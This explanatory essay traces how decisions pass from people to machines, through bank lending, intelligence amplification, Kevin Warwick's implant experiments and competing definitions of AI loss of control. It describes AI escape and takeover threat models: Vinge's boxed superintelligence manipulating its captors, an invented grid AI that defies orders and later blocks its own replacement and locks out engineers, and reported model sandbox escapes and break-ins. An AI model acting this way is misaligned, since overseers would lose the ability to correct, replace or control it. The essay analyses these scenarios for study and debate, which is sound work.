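# When machine intelligence decides without human control, and the case for augmenting humans

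## Machines alone, people with machines, and control over decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as reading a medical scan or judging a credit risk. Some researchers, including Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who experimented with implants in his own body, think AI becomes dangerous when machines rather than people make the important decisions. A proposed answer is to augment people, through implants, genetics or close work with AI, so that human intelligence stays ahead of machine intelligence. Whether that could work depends on what it means to make a decision and to control one, and both are hard to define even in ordinary business.

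In the oldest lending arrangement, a loan officer reads the applicant's accounts, perhaps meets the applicant, and approves or rejects the loan. Consumer credit worked that way for most of its history, according to *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) from PYMNTS, a news outlet that covers payments and banking.

Many loan officers now work with software. By the time bankers meet to discuss a company's request, AI tools may have scored the borrower and drafted the loan memo (PYMNTS, *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan*, 2026). *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes how the Canadian-American bank TD uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to gather missing documents and verify data for mortgage applications. People who work with AI through ordinary screens, keyboards and speech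 form a human–AI team.

A pure machine intelligence is a system that makes and carries out decisions with no human contribution to the thinking behind them. For example, a model scores an application for funding, and the system then accepts or refuses it and sends the money if it accepts.

It can be hard to tell whether a person and a machine are deciding together or the machine is deciding alone. A banker who signs every memo the software drafts is officially the decision-maker but contributes only a signature. Banks can also move towards letting the machine decide alone without anyone choosing to do so. PYMNTS reports that they often let AI score borrowers and draft memos without updating their own rules.

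### What control over a decision can mean

Control can mean that someone understands a decision, that someone can stop it in time, or that someone can reverse it afterwards.

A loan officer who understands a refusal can explain it, and might notice that the reason is a bad one. A model that weighs hundreds of variables may produce a score that nobody at the bank can trace back to reasons. Stopping a decision takes a person with the authority to do it and enough time before the decision takes effect. If the software approves a loan and pays it out within a second, an officer who reads the log the next morning may understand the decision fully but is too late to stop it. The bank can reverse a refusal by offering the loan a week later, but it can't give the applicant a house that another buyer has since bought. An error that does little harm in one loan is harder to reverse when it is repeated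 across a year of lending, and may then bankrupt the bank.

A bank can have some of this control without the rest. It might hold every loan above a certain size for a day, so that a manager can stop one without knowing how it was scored. But the manager still needs a reason to stop one loan rather than another, so the power to stop loans is less useful when nobody understands the scores. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, tells banks that besides considering an agent's capabilities, they have to limit what they delegate, work out the consequences of errors and establish who can intervene. A bank could do these things badly even with a very simple program.

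Intelligence and control are separate properties, so software can be more intelligent than its user while the user stays in control. *Intelligence Amplification*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), uses a chess program as its example. A program that only follows good moves its programmer wrote down can play no better than the programmer, but one that computes more alternatives and records its successes and failures comes to choose better moves than the programmer could. The programmer can still switch it off in the middle of a game. A ten-line lending rule with a misplaced decimal point has no intelligence, yet it can approve bad loans throughout a holiday weekend before anyone stops it.

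Intelligence still matters, though. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people could not safely confine a machine that thinks far faster than they do. He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner in a house, with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. One of their days would feel like about 2,700 years to the prisoner. Sooner or later the prisoner would come up with advice that seemed helpful but would also allow an escape. Vinge also distrusted rules built into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour whoever left them out.

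The prison story assumes that the machine wants to escape, but a chess program has no such desire. The argument from competition applies even if the machine doesn't want to escape, and any banker who is losing customers to a faster lender will recognise the pressure it describes.

### Amplifying a mind or building one

Intelligence amplification has long been a rival approach to research on thinking machines. It means using technology to make people more capable thinkers rather than building a separate machine that thinks, although the phrase originally referred to building such a machine.

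The idea of amplifying human intelligence goes back to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts with the limits of human intelligence. Tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. Ashby wrote that the Romans may have thought of breeding stronger slaves when they needed more strength, but the gain came with the steam engine. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower, though his muscles supply only about a tenth of one. If his thinking were amplified in the same ratio, ten thousand to one, he would have an IQ of a million. IQ scores don't multiply like horsepower, but the analogy is useful for what follows.

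For Ashby, solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing candidates is easy, and even a noisy vacuum tube can do it. Ashby argued that a small selection can set off a much larger one, so a machine can outdo its designer even if it selects only what it was designed to select. In his example, he chooses between two plumbers, which is a selection of one bit, the information in a choice between two equal options. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. In the same way, people could state a goal and leave the machine to find the means. His sample goal was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family.

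The machine would find the means by trial and error. Ashby coupled it to the system he wanted to regulate, and it disturbed that system at random until the stated conditions held, then stopped. His homeostat, a small working version, tried settings at random from about 300,000 combinations until its four needles came to rest at the centre.

Blind trial looks hopeless for anything the size of an economy if all the components must be set together, because a thousand components with a hundred settings each make 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought social and economic problems might break up in this way, at least in part, but admitted that nobody had properly explored the question.

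Once it is running, Ashby's amplifier works "without further reference to the designer". Few people today would describe that as helping a human to think, because the amplifier is a separate machine pursuing a goal that people wrote. They control it only as well as they chose the goal. A police state could meet all three of Ashby's conditions. He did suggest letting the machine search for an answer in a model of the world before anyone acted in the real one. His reason was speed, but this would also give people time to review the answer, and they could reject it.

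Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed adapting astronauts' bodies to space because they thought it dangerous to rely on a bubble of earthly air. They coined the word "cyborg" for a body joined to devices that extend its self-regulation without the person's attention. One component already existed, a capsule under the skin that could release as little as 0.01 millilitres of a drug a day for 200 days. Adding a sensor turns it into a control loop. The sensor measures blood pressure, the device compares the reading with a target, and the difference sets the dose.

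Clynes and Kline wrote that an astronaut who has to keep checking equipment merely to stay alive is "a slave to the machine". Their cyborg would take over the upkeep of the body, leaving the person free to think and make decisions. Their definition doesn't include any increase in intelligence. They allowed an uncomfortable exception to the astronaut's control over decisions. An astronaut in a psychotic episode may deny being ill and refuse medication, so they wanted a crewmate or people on Earth to be able to trigger the injection.

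In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, proposed using computers, without surgery, to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect working with a computer at a screen three feet across. The architect cuts an excavation into a hillside, puts up walls and asks for the view from the road. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto that road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. He sees each change as he makes it and can undo it. His understanding is more limited, because he takes the glare calculation on trust.

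Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's phrase because he wanted to fit existing human intelligence better to its problems, not raise it. He later accepted it because a trained person with good language, methods and tools, taken as a whole system, shows more intelligence than the same person unaided. To get a feel for how much tools matter, he made one worse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. He reasoned that if pencils had always been like that, people would have written down fewer calculations and careful arguments, and their ideas would have developed differently. The demonstration is charming but weak evidence. His view of where intelligence lies matters more for control, because if it belongs to the whole system, the total can grow while the human share shrinks.

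In 1993 Vinge described intelligence amplification as an alternative to AI for reaching greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected within thirty years. He thought amplification was very likely the easier route because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Building on those solutions should be easier than first working out what a mind is and then building a machine that has everything a mind requires. He counted quite modest things as amplification, and guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed, among other things, chess tournaments open to human–computer teams and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it.

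Vinge's argument that amplifying humans would be easier than building machine minds has held up poorly. Engineers built capable systems by training large networks on huge amounts of data, without first having to find out what a mind is, and they only partly understand how those systems work. Vinge's doubts about safety hold up better. He had hoped that amplification would turn out to be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite. Vinge noted that humans carry the effects of millions of years of deadly competition, and that a creature made from scratch might be more benign.

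### Human, cyborg and AI periods

In 2023 a group of researchers who study strategy for advanced AI suggested looking at each field of work separately, rather than at the world as a whole. A field begins in a human period, in which people clearly outperform AI, though software may help a little. In a cyborg period (the term doesn't imply implants), people and AI have different strengths, and teams of the two outperform either alone. In an AI period, the machine outperforms people, and adding a person either doesn't help or makes the results worse.

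The researchers put chess and Go in the AI period, programming, visual art and trading in the cyborg period, and leading a company in the human period, though such placements quickly become outdated. They also acknowledged that a field might have a very short cyborg period or skip it, and that some fields might never reach an AI period.

A person can make a team worse by overruling the machine at the wrong times, even though they could always accept its answer. Someone who always accepts it adds nothing, and someone who sometimes overrules it has to know when. Suppose the human's answer is better in only one case out of a thousand, and nothing distinguishes that case from the others. Then nearly every intervention makes the result worse, and the best policy for performance is never to intervene, which may be what the banker who signs every memo already does.

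The periods describe who performs best, not who decides. A bank can let software decide on loans because it is cheap, even if it does worse than the bank's officers, or keep an officer in charge of software that does better. Even in an AI period, a well-behaved system would need people to tell it what they want, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them part of the team or only its customers.

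The order in which machines change different fields could matter a great deal. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If machines speed it up before they speed up AI research, people have better tools for controlling later systems. If AI research speeds up first, people may face much stronger systems with the old tools. Governments and companies might manage to bargain over limits on AI if machines get good at helping people reach agreements before they get good at most other things. If machines first get good at persuasion and at spreading ideas, one idea that catches on might be that handing power to AI is virtuous.

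Nobody can forecast that order well, so the researchers rely on correcting course along the way. This requires power, so they regard cyborg periods as pivotal. During those periods, people working with AI can do more than ever before, see more clearly what very advanced systems will be like, and probably make the main choices about where to use such systems. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, those who dislike the direction may no longer be able to change it.

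This argument is about AI as a whole, and the researchers were unsure how far it holds for any single field. Chess is a reason for doubt, because machines outclass every human player, yet people still write the rules, run the tournaments and own the computers. Machines surpassed people at chess without causing a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no ready way to regain it. The worry is about fields that give power over other fields, such as research, persuasion and military strategy. If machines lead in enough of those, people may have no way left to correct them.

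Augmentation is meant to prolong the cyborg period, or to keep people ahead of machines without one. It could fail in two ways. People might keep control of decisions but fall behind, as a bank's board would if it kept firm limits on software that none of its members could match. Or a trader with an implant might match any machine for speed, but only the implant would be making the choices. So two questions apply to chess players, doctors, soldiers and people with electrodes in their brains: can augmented humans keep pace with machines, and would they still be the ones deciding?

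## Kevin Warwick's warning and his implant experiments

Kevin Warwick was professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, in England, when he began warning that machines would take over from people. In *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) he argued that robots would become far more intelligent than humans and might treat humans as humans treat animals. A chapter of the revised edition, which Fehlinger (1999) quoted at length on a mailing list, describes the year 2050. In this future, machines put people to work at 12, with brains trimmed to remove anger and abstract thought, and incinerate them when they wear out, usually at 27 or 28.

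The scenario is lurid, but there is an argument behind it. Warwick set it out piecemeal in books, articles and interviews between 1997 and 2019, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, since many animals are stronger or faster.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
3. Whoever is more intelligent makes the decisions.
4. People will not be able to take the decisions back by switching the machines off, because they will depend on them too much.
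5. People should therefore join their brains to machines, so that human intelligence rises along with machine intelligence.

*Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), an article published the week the book came out, makes the points about animals and switching off. Warwick made his other points most directly in a 2019 interview with BBVA OpenMind, a website run by a Spanish bank. He said that if machines became more intelligent than humans, the machines would make the decisions, and people might not even be around. He called enhancing humans with AI "the way we have to go".

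### Does the more intelligent party decide?

Intelligence clearly helped people dominate other animals, but Warwick himself gave a reason to doubt that it is enough for dominance. If a superhuman with a thousand times the normal brain power appeared, he wrote, other people could probably end the threat by dropping that person into the Thames one night in concrete boots. Warwick thought machines would be harder to get rid of, because a network can spread its intelligence over a wide area and armies might give it weapons. He wrote that without some physical means of acting, such systems would be limited to taking over banking, the stock exchange and trade, but even that seems like a good deal of power.

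Warwick expected machines to overtake people because they were already ahead in speed, memory and arithmetic, and could sense things that people can't, such as ultrasound and X-rays, as he explained in *Professor cyborg*, a 1999 profile in Salon. This part of his argument has held up best, but his own view of intelligence complicates it. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), he treated intelligence in his book *QI* as subjective and as having many dimensions, which a single number can't capture. On that view, a machine can be far ahead of people at arithmetic and far behind at judging whom to trust, and there may be no fact about which of them is more intelligent overall.

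The vagueness weakens the argument most where it moves from machines being more intelligent to machines making the decisions. Andrew (1999) pointed out in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the revised edition, that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which comes close to a tautology. If intelligence means the power to dominate, the more intelligent party ends up in charge by definition, but a machine's memory and arithmetic are poor evidence that it is becoming more intelligent. If intelligence means skill at mental work, they are much better evidence, but Warwick still has to show that this skill brings power.

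Thomas Donaldson, reviewing the book for *Cryonics* magazine, didn't think it did. In a summary that Grigg (1999) posted to a mailing list, Donaldson observes that the brightest people don't often run businesses or governments, and that brilliant, educated Greek slaves served Roman masters without rebelling. But those slaves presumably wanted their freedom, so the example mainly shows that an empire with an army can hold clever people down. A Greek tutor was also, at most, somewhat cleverer than his owner, which tells us little about a machine as far ahead of people as people are of dogs.

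Donaldson's other, better objection is that a machine would need a desire to take over, and desires don't come automatically with intelligence. People could also program machines to consult them about anything outside the delegated work.

Warwick tended to assume the desire, as Vinge's prison story does. In the BBVA OpenMind interview, he wondered whether an AI would put up with people staying in control while they made stupid decisions. But his book, as Andrew reports it, traced the threat to machines that people give a goal of self-preservation, or that develop one. Autonomous weapons are likely to have some such goal, because a missile that gets shot down is no use. Computer networks that trade stocks might acquire one too, and they run without human checks for the sake of speed. It isn't obvious why a trading network would start protecting itself, but self-preservation at least supplies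 the missing motive, and engineers could look for it.

Even if machines had a motive to take over, the outcome would depend on who was fighting whom. Andrew thought the right comparison was between a breakaway group of machines and people working with loyal machines, rather than between a machine and an isolated human brain. This makes a takeover rather less likely, but only if the loyal machines are about as capable as the rebels and really are loyal. When most machines share a few designs, a fault that turns one against people may turn the rest. A reviewer of *Robo Sapiens*, another book on the future of robots, objected that theories of takeover treat the brainy kind of intelligence as all-powerful, and was more worried about what robots would allow people to do to one another.

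These objections don't refute a more modest claim, that competition pushes armies, like banks, to hand decisions to faster machines. Warwick's example was a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft, without any human action. If the enemy has such a system too, each side is tempted to let its machine fire first, because waiting for a person could mean losing. Generals in that position would have sensible reasons for giving up the decision in advance, and would do so even if the machine's only advantage was speed.

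The same example shows why switching off might fail. A country that turned off its automatic defences would leave itself open to attack, and Warwick thought it was already impossible to turn off the Internet. That was an overstatement, but he was right that switching off a machine does more harm as people depend on it more. This is also true of systems with no intelligence, such as a power grid.

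Warwick seems to have partly accepted that a machine needn't be very intelligent to escape human control. In *Professor Kevin Warwick* (Abram, 2019), an oral history, he said that a fairly simple military machine could be dangerous if it learned for itself to tell friends from enemies, since it might classify its owners as enemies. Twenty years earlier, he had told Salon that it was "rubbish" to think people could always determine what a machine would do. His evidence then was a set of small wheeled robots that taught themselves to move around a pen without hitting the walls. His claim has held true for today's much larger learning systems.

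Even if machines will take over decisions unless somebody acts, people don't necessarily have to join with them. Warwick's own *March of the Machines* called for an anti-proliferation treaty. Whitby (2000), in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, recommended failsafe mechanisms and keeping final decisions with humans. He also thought a takeover would be easier if intelligent devices were everywhere, and suggested, a little mischievously, that one of the best ways to have technology always with you was to implant it, as Warwick had.

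Warwick argued that implants would let people harness machine intelligence directly through a physical link. The abstract of his 2001 talk to BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes such a link as a way for humans to stay in control of machines, however intelligent the machines become. It then raises the question of whether implants will provide the answer hoped for. By then Warwick had tried one implant and was planning another.

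### The transponder in his arm

The first implant was a glass capsule about two and a half centimetres long, containing memory chips. Manufacturers made such capsules to identify computers, and Warwick's group already had a building that tracked people as they walked through its doorways. Around 1996 or 1997 the group began to discuss putting a capsule inside a person. Warwick told Abram that one exploded when they boiled it to sterilise it. Warwick's family doctor found a safer method and put a capsule in his left arm in August 1998.

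For nine or ten days, Warwick's implant opened doors and turned on lights in the building, and a computer greeted him by name at the entrance. Critics said a smartcard could do all this. According to Boran's *Where man and machine will meet*, Warwick agreed but said they had missed the point, which was that a signal from inside the body could make technology respond.

The capsule sent its signal from inside Warwick's body, but it had no connection to his nerves, and the doorway sensors would have registered it equally well in his coat pocket. Warwick told Salon that he began to feel close to the computer after a few days, though this is evidence only about his own reaction.

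### The electrodes in his nerve

The second experiment, in 2002, used a device that researchers in Utah had developed, a 4-millimetre square carrying 100 spikes, which Warwick compared to a hairbrush. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics*, he writes that each spike is 1.5 millimetres long and tapers to a tip less than 0.09 millimetres wide. By his account, the device had previously been implanted only in the nerves of chickens, and he had to sign a note saying that his group would not use it in humans.

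Surgeons spent two hours putting the array into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, just below the wrist. This nerve carries commands to muscles of the hand and sensations back from it. The group had hoped to implant the electronics as well, but a surgeon refused to implant anything the size of a cigarette packet. *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) describes how 22 wires instead ran eight inches under the skin and came out below the elbow. A circuit board there amplified, filtered and digitized the nerve signals. With 22 wires for 100 electrodes, most of the electrodes can't have had their own wire.

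The implant stayed in for 96 days. In *Invasive neural prosthesis for neural signal detection and nerve stimulation*, Gasson, Hutt and colleagues (2005) reported no infection and no noticeable loss of feeling or movement in the hand, and later tests found no measurable lasting damage. These results are reassuring, but they come from a single healthy volunteer, who also co-wrote the paper.

The implant carried signals both ways. When Warwick moved his hand, the electrodes picked up activity in the nerve, and a computer separated it from noise and turned it into commands. He used these commands to drive a wheelchair, change the colour of a piece of jewellery and alter the behaviour of some small robots. The computer also sent pulses of current into the nerve. Warwick told Boran that he needed six weeks to learn to recognise them reliably. When he was blindfolded and connected to ultrasonic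 sensors, he felt more pulses as an object came closer and could judge its distance.

The best-known trial sent signals to and from Warwick's nerve at the same time. When he moved his own hand at Columbia University in New York, signals from the nerve travelled over the Internet to a robot hand in Reading, England, and made it close. Sensors in the robot's fingertips sent signals back, which he received as pulses in his arm that came faster the harder the hand gripped. His task was to make the hand grip an object he couldn't see with just enough force to hold it, and he called the result very successful.

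On 10 June 2002 Warwick's wife, Irena, joined the experiment. The same family doctor pushed electrodes into a nerve in her arm for the afternoon. Each time she closed her hand, a computer detected the signal and sent it over the Internet to a second computer, which passed it by radio to the equipment on Warwick's arm. Warwick told Selim and Drinkell that he felt a tingling, like a mild electric shock. Each pulse carried at most one bit of information.

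Before the experiment, Warwick had hoped for much more. He told Salon that he might record the nerve signals that went with an emotion and play them back, and that feelings such as anger might pass between him and his wife. Afterwards he described the result differently to different audiences. In *Thought communication and control*, Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2004) called the link a first step towards thought communication, which would need implants in the central nervous system. In 2006, however, Warwick told a journalist that it was the first purely electronic communication from brain to brain. Giulio Ruffini, a researcher in the field, disagreed in Defense One's *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (2014), because the signals had gone through nerves outside the brain, with the hand as an intermediary. Ruffini was right about that, and the 2004 paper is consistent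 with his correction.

Moving the electrodes from nerves to the brain may not be enough to transmit thoughts. John Chapin, a neuroscientist in New York who steered rats by stimulating their brains, told Selim and Drinkell that thought-to-thought communication was effectively impossible. The motor cortex handles simple movements, but abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout the brain. Warwick answered that it might be extremely difficult, but that nobody could know it was impossible, and pointed out that stimulating certain areas already produced basic emotions such as fear. That is a fair reply to the claim of impossibility, though producing fear with a current falls far short of sending someone an idea.

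The experiments showed that a healthy person can live with such a device for three months, that a computer can read usable commands from a nerve, and that the brain can learn to interpret an artificial signal. Philip Kennedy, who had implanted electrodes in patients' brains, defended the work by arguing that any observation in such a new field mattered, especially one on a human. Surgeons have since used the same kind of array to help paralysed people move a cursor or a robot arm.

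None of the five trials that Warwick lists measured reasoning or memory, so they can't show that the implant improved either. He argued that an implant for communication would necessarily raise intelligence, because communication is so important to it. But his wife could have told him far more by speaking, which he considered slow and error-prone. The trials also don't show that the nerve was a better route than an ordinary one. A buzzer strapped to his skin might have given him the same sense of distance, and testing him with one would have been an easy way to find out.

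The trials provide even less evidence about control. Warwick alone decided when to close the robot hand, because the hand could not make decisions. An experiment relevant to his warning would connect a person to a machine that was better at the task and record whose choice prevailed.

### How his dates fared

The back cover of *March of the Machines*, quoted in VICE's *We Must End Our Obsession with Robots That Look Like Humans*, predicted robots with the brain power of cats in five years and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. The publisher's description was bolder, predicting that robots might match humans in ten years. Publishers often write such texts, so the wording may not be Warwick's. Nobody had built a robot with the abilities of a cat by 2002, or one with those of a human by 2007. The ten-to-fifty-year range extends to 2047, which makes that prediction very loose.

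In 1999 Warwick told Salon that computer brains would be roughly as powerful as human ones, if not more so, in 20 to 30 years, or between 2019 and 2029. That forecast looks good, though he could have meant different things by "power". By late 2026 AI systems were outperforming specialists at many kinds of mental work.

In 2013 Warwick predicted that within 10 to 15 years it might be possible to build a robot with a brain the same size as a human one. When BBVA OpenMind asked about this six years later, he said he didn't think anybody had managed it, with brain cells or with computers, and then talked about how widely commercial AI had spread. If size means the number of cells, the gap was enormous. His group had run a small wheeled robot on a culture of 100,000 to 150,000 rat neurons, and he put the human brain at 100 billion. The capable AI systems that did arrive did not depend on matching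 that number in a robot.

Warwick's predictions for implants were less accurate. Writing after the 2004 paper, Cerqui and Warwick considered communication by thought a realistic possibility within the coming decade and called a brain-to-brain repeat of the experiment "straightforward enough". In 2019 Warwick told Abram that his group had not yet done it and that, as far as he knew, nobody had carried out further experiments on enhancing healthy people. He had called the whole thing a race against time, yet by his own account machines had advanced roughly on schedule while human enhancement had barely begun.

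Other researchers objected to the publicity. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000), Simon Colton and the committee of Britain's biggest AI society complained that Warwick distorted the image of their field. Inman Harvey, at the University of Sussex, called his predictions ridiculous. Some were ridiculous, but the forecast for computer brains was closer to the truth than many sober people would have conceded at the time.

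### Augmented people and everyone else

Warwick did not expect augmented people to look after unaugmented people. "Why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?" he asked Boran, adding that this might split society. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics* he predicted that people with implants would outperform those who chose to remain "mere (unchipped) humans". He wondered whether ordinary people would fall far behind on the evolutionary ladder, but wrote that we would just have to see.

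If the more intelligent party makes the decisions, as Warwick argues, then augmented people will make them for everybody else, just as machines would have done. Augmentation keeps decisions human only in the sense that some humans, or their descendants, make them. For a person who can't afford an implant or doesn't want one, this may differ little from having machines decide. Warwick could answer that augmented people would at least share a history and a body with the rest, but he told BBVA OpenMind that the technology would make people very different and not better as humans.

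He thought society was unlikely to spread the technology evenly. In the same interview, he said that people have always used new tools for financial and political gain, and gave the example of Europeans using theirs to exploit other countries. That example supports a different conclusion from his. Europeans conquered other peoples because they had ships, guns and governments willing to use them, not because they were more intelligent.

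An implant could give someone that sort of power without making them more intelligent. Warwick imagined a soldier who stays at home while a tank on a distant battlefield serves as part of his body. Who owned the tank would greatly affect whether such a soldier listened to ordinary people.

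## Definitions of the point at which humans stop deciding

Warwick warned that machines would end up making the decisions, but he never specified what would have to happen first. Other writers have been more exact. Some think machines would have to seize control, while others think people could give it away without meaning to. They also disagree about whether humans stop deciding when the harm occurs or years earlier.

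An invented case makes the disagreements easier to see. A country hands its national power grid to an AI system over ten years:

- Year 1: The system forecasts demand and suggests which power stations to run. Operators in the control room approve each suggestion.
- Year 3: Neighbouring grids now trade electricity second by second, and approval takes minutes. The grid company lets the system act first, though operators can still overrule it.
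- Year 4: Parliament votes on a bill that would make the company keep enough trained staff and manual controls to run the grid by hand. The company and its biggest customers lobby against the cost, and the bill narrowly fails.
- Year 5: The system cuts off a factory that it had orders to supply. Operators notice after twenty minutes, reconnect the factory and tighten the system's limits.
- Year 7: The last operators who could run the grid by hand retire. Switching the system off would now black out the country for months.
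- Year 9: The system decides who gets a new connection and at what price. The energy ministry adopts its plans because nobody there can produce better ones, and another AI system answers complaints. Voters elect a government that promises to change this, and nothing changes.
- Year 10: The company tries to install a newer system. The old one blocks the change and locks the engineers out. To get the grid back, they would have to rebuild the controls at every substation.

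### Takeover and loss of control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead, in technology and other areas, big enough to let whoever holds it dominate the world completely. The term fits scenarios in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, and then strikes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a slower alternative, says that such scenarios, along with deliberate misuse, motivate most work on existential risk from AI.

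Bostrom's standard, a decisive strategic advantage, concerns who could dominate the world rather than who makes the decisions. By that standard, the point never comes in the history of the grid, because a system that controls one country's electricity can do that country terrible damage but can't dominate the world. A government with a large enough lead in AI could meet the standard even if its ministers made every decision themselves.

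The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control more broadly. It covers any case in which at least one general-purpose AI system comes to act "outside of anyone's control" and people could take control back only at enormous cost, or not at all. More than 100 experts guided this survey of the research. Its writing group included two researchers who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who thinks people can keep control of AI without much difficulty. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the survey gives no single verdict on how likely loss of control is.

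Under this definition, the grid company loses control in year 10. In year 9, the system would still have followed new targets from the company. The word "anyone's" means that a system that obeys a dictator is still under control, even if the dictator's subjects object to it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and bases response planning on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". The country could regain control by rebuilding every substation, though this would mean months of blackouts. If the system could also stop the rebuilding, regaining control would be impossible. Humans would not necessarily go extinct, but they would have to live indefinitely with whatever the system did.

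Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. They treat the passive kind, in which people rely on AI too heavily to keep control, as a separate matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which appeared six months later, counts both kinds if there is "no clear path to regaining control". Year 7, when the last skilled operators retire, could meet that condition unless somebody has a plan for training new ones. A government that follows the Consensus could therefore date loss of control three years earlier than one that follows the chapter.

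*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Suppose that in year 8 a faulty update breaks the system that runs the grid, and nobody remembers how to restart the power stations without it. Neither the country nor the system would then control the electricity supply, and people who had watched only for machines that seek power would have missed the danger.

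### A single unsanctioned act

The factory's power cut in year 5 is not a loss of control on any of these definitions. The system did something its operators had forbidden, but they noticed it, reversed it and changed the system. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between today's unintended behaviour and the severe scenarios, which they think would require three things together: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that provides the opportunity. Energy grids are among their examples of critical settings. The grid's system was in such a setting in year 5, but it did not hide what it had done or resist correction.

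In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen the relevant abilities only in rudimentary form, in laboratory settings. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The break-in was unsanctioned and affected a real company, but Hall gives no indication that OpenAI lost the power to stop its models.

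Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September, saw this and similar break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the break-ins had generally been security incidents that better practices could address. He admitted that alignment looked much harder to work on than his own field.

Failures of operations and of alignment could both contribute to a model's break-in. An operational failure can explain how the model got in, but not why it tried. When Anthropic's own models broke into real systems during tests, the company first described the incidents as failures of operations more than of alignment. After finding another incident, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Under either explanation, a break-in that people can end is not a lasting loss of control.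 But a model that is reckless in a test may also be reckless in a control room, where the damage would be harder to undo.

### Dependence

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quotes a passage in which people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. They neither hand power to the machines nor lose it in a fight. In time, the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines are then "in effective control", and people can't turn them off because that "would amount to suicide".

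Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who named its author, the Unabomber Theodore Kaczynski, only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

By this argument, the grid reaches the point in year 7, three years before any machine disobeys in earnest. Warwick relied on the same idea when he said that people would be unable to switch the machines off. But people can depend on something without being controlled by it, as a city depends on its water pumps. In year 7 the grid's system is still pursuing the company's targets, and the company can change them. Kaczynski's other condition, that people can no longer make the decisions intelligently, seems more important, because people who can't judge the system's choices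 can't tell whether their own instructions are any good.

Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. The average person might still control a car or a home computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. Humans would still make the decisions, but most people would have no part in them. Warwick's augmented people raise much the same worry, except that their advantage would come from implants.

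When Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis about his fears, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which he seemed to find comforting. Later writers have treated this gradualness as the central problem.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the day that matters for planning is when those working to reduce the danger "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", rather than the day of the takeover itself, which people usually have in mind. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made a similar point about climate change, where the effects come so late that people may pass the point of no return well before they feel them.

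Kokotajlo gives three examples in which it is already too late, although no AI rules anything. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals who don't believe in the danger are about to release their own. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and are so profitable that political opposition prevents a slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take a warning seriously.

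The grid's history resembles the second example, and its point of no return was probably year 4, when the bill failed. At that point, operators could still overrule the system, and the country had suffered no harm. After the vote, however, skilled staff began to leave, and the companies that profited from the system grew richer.

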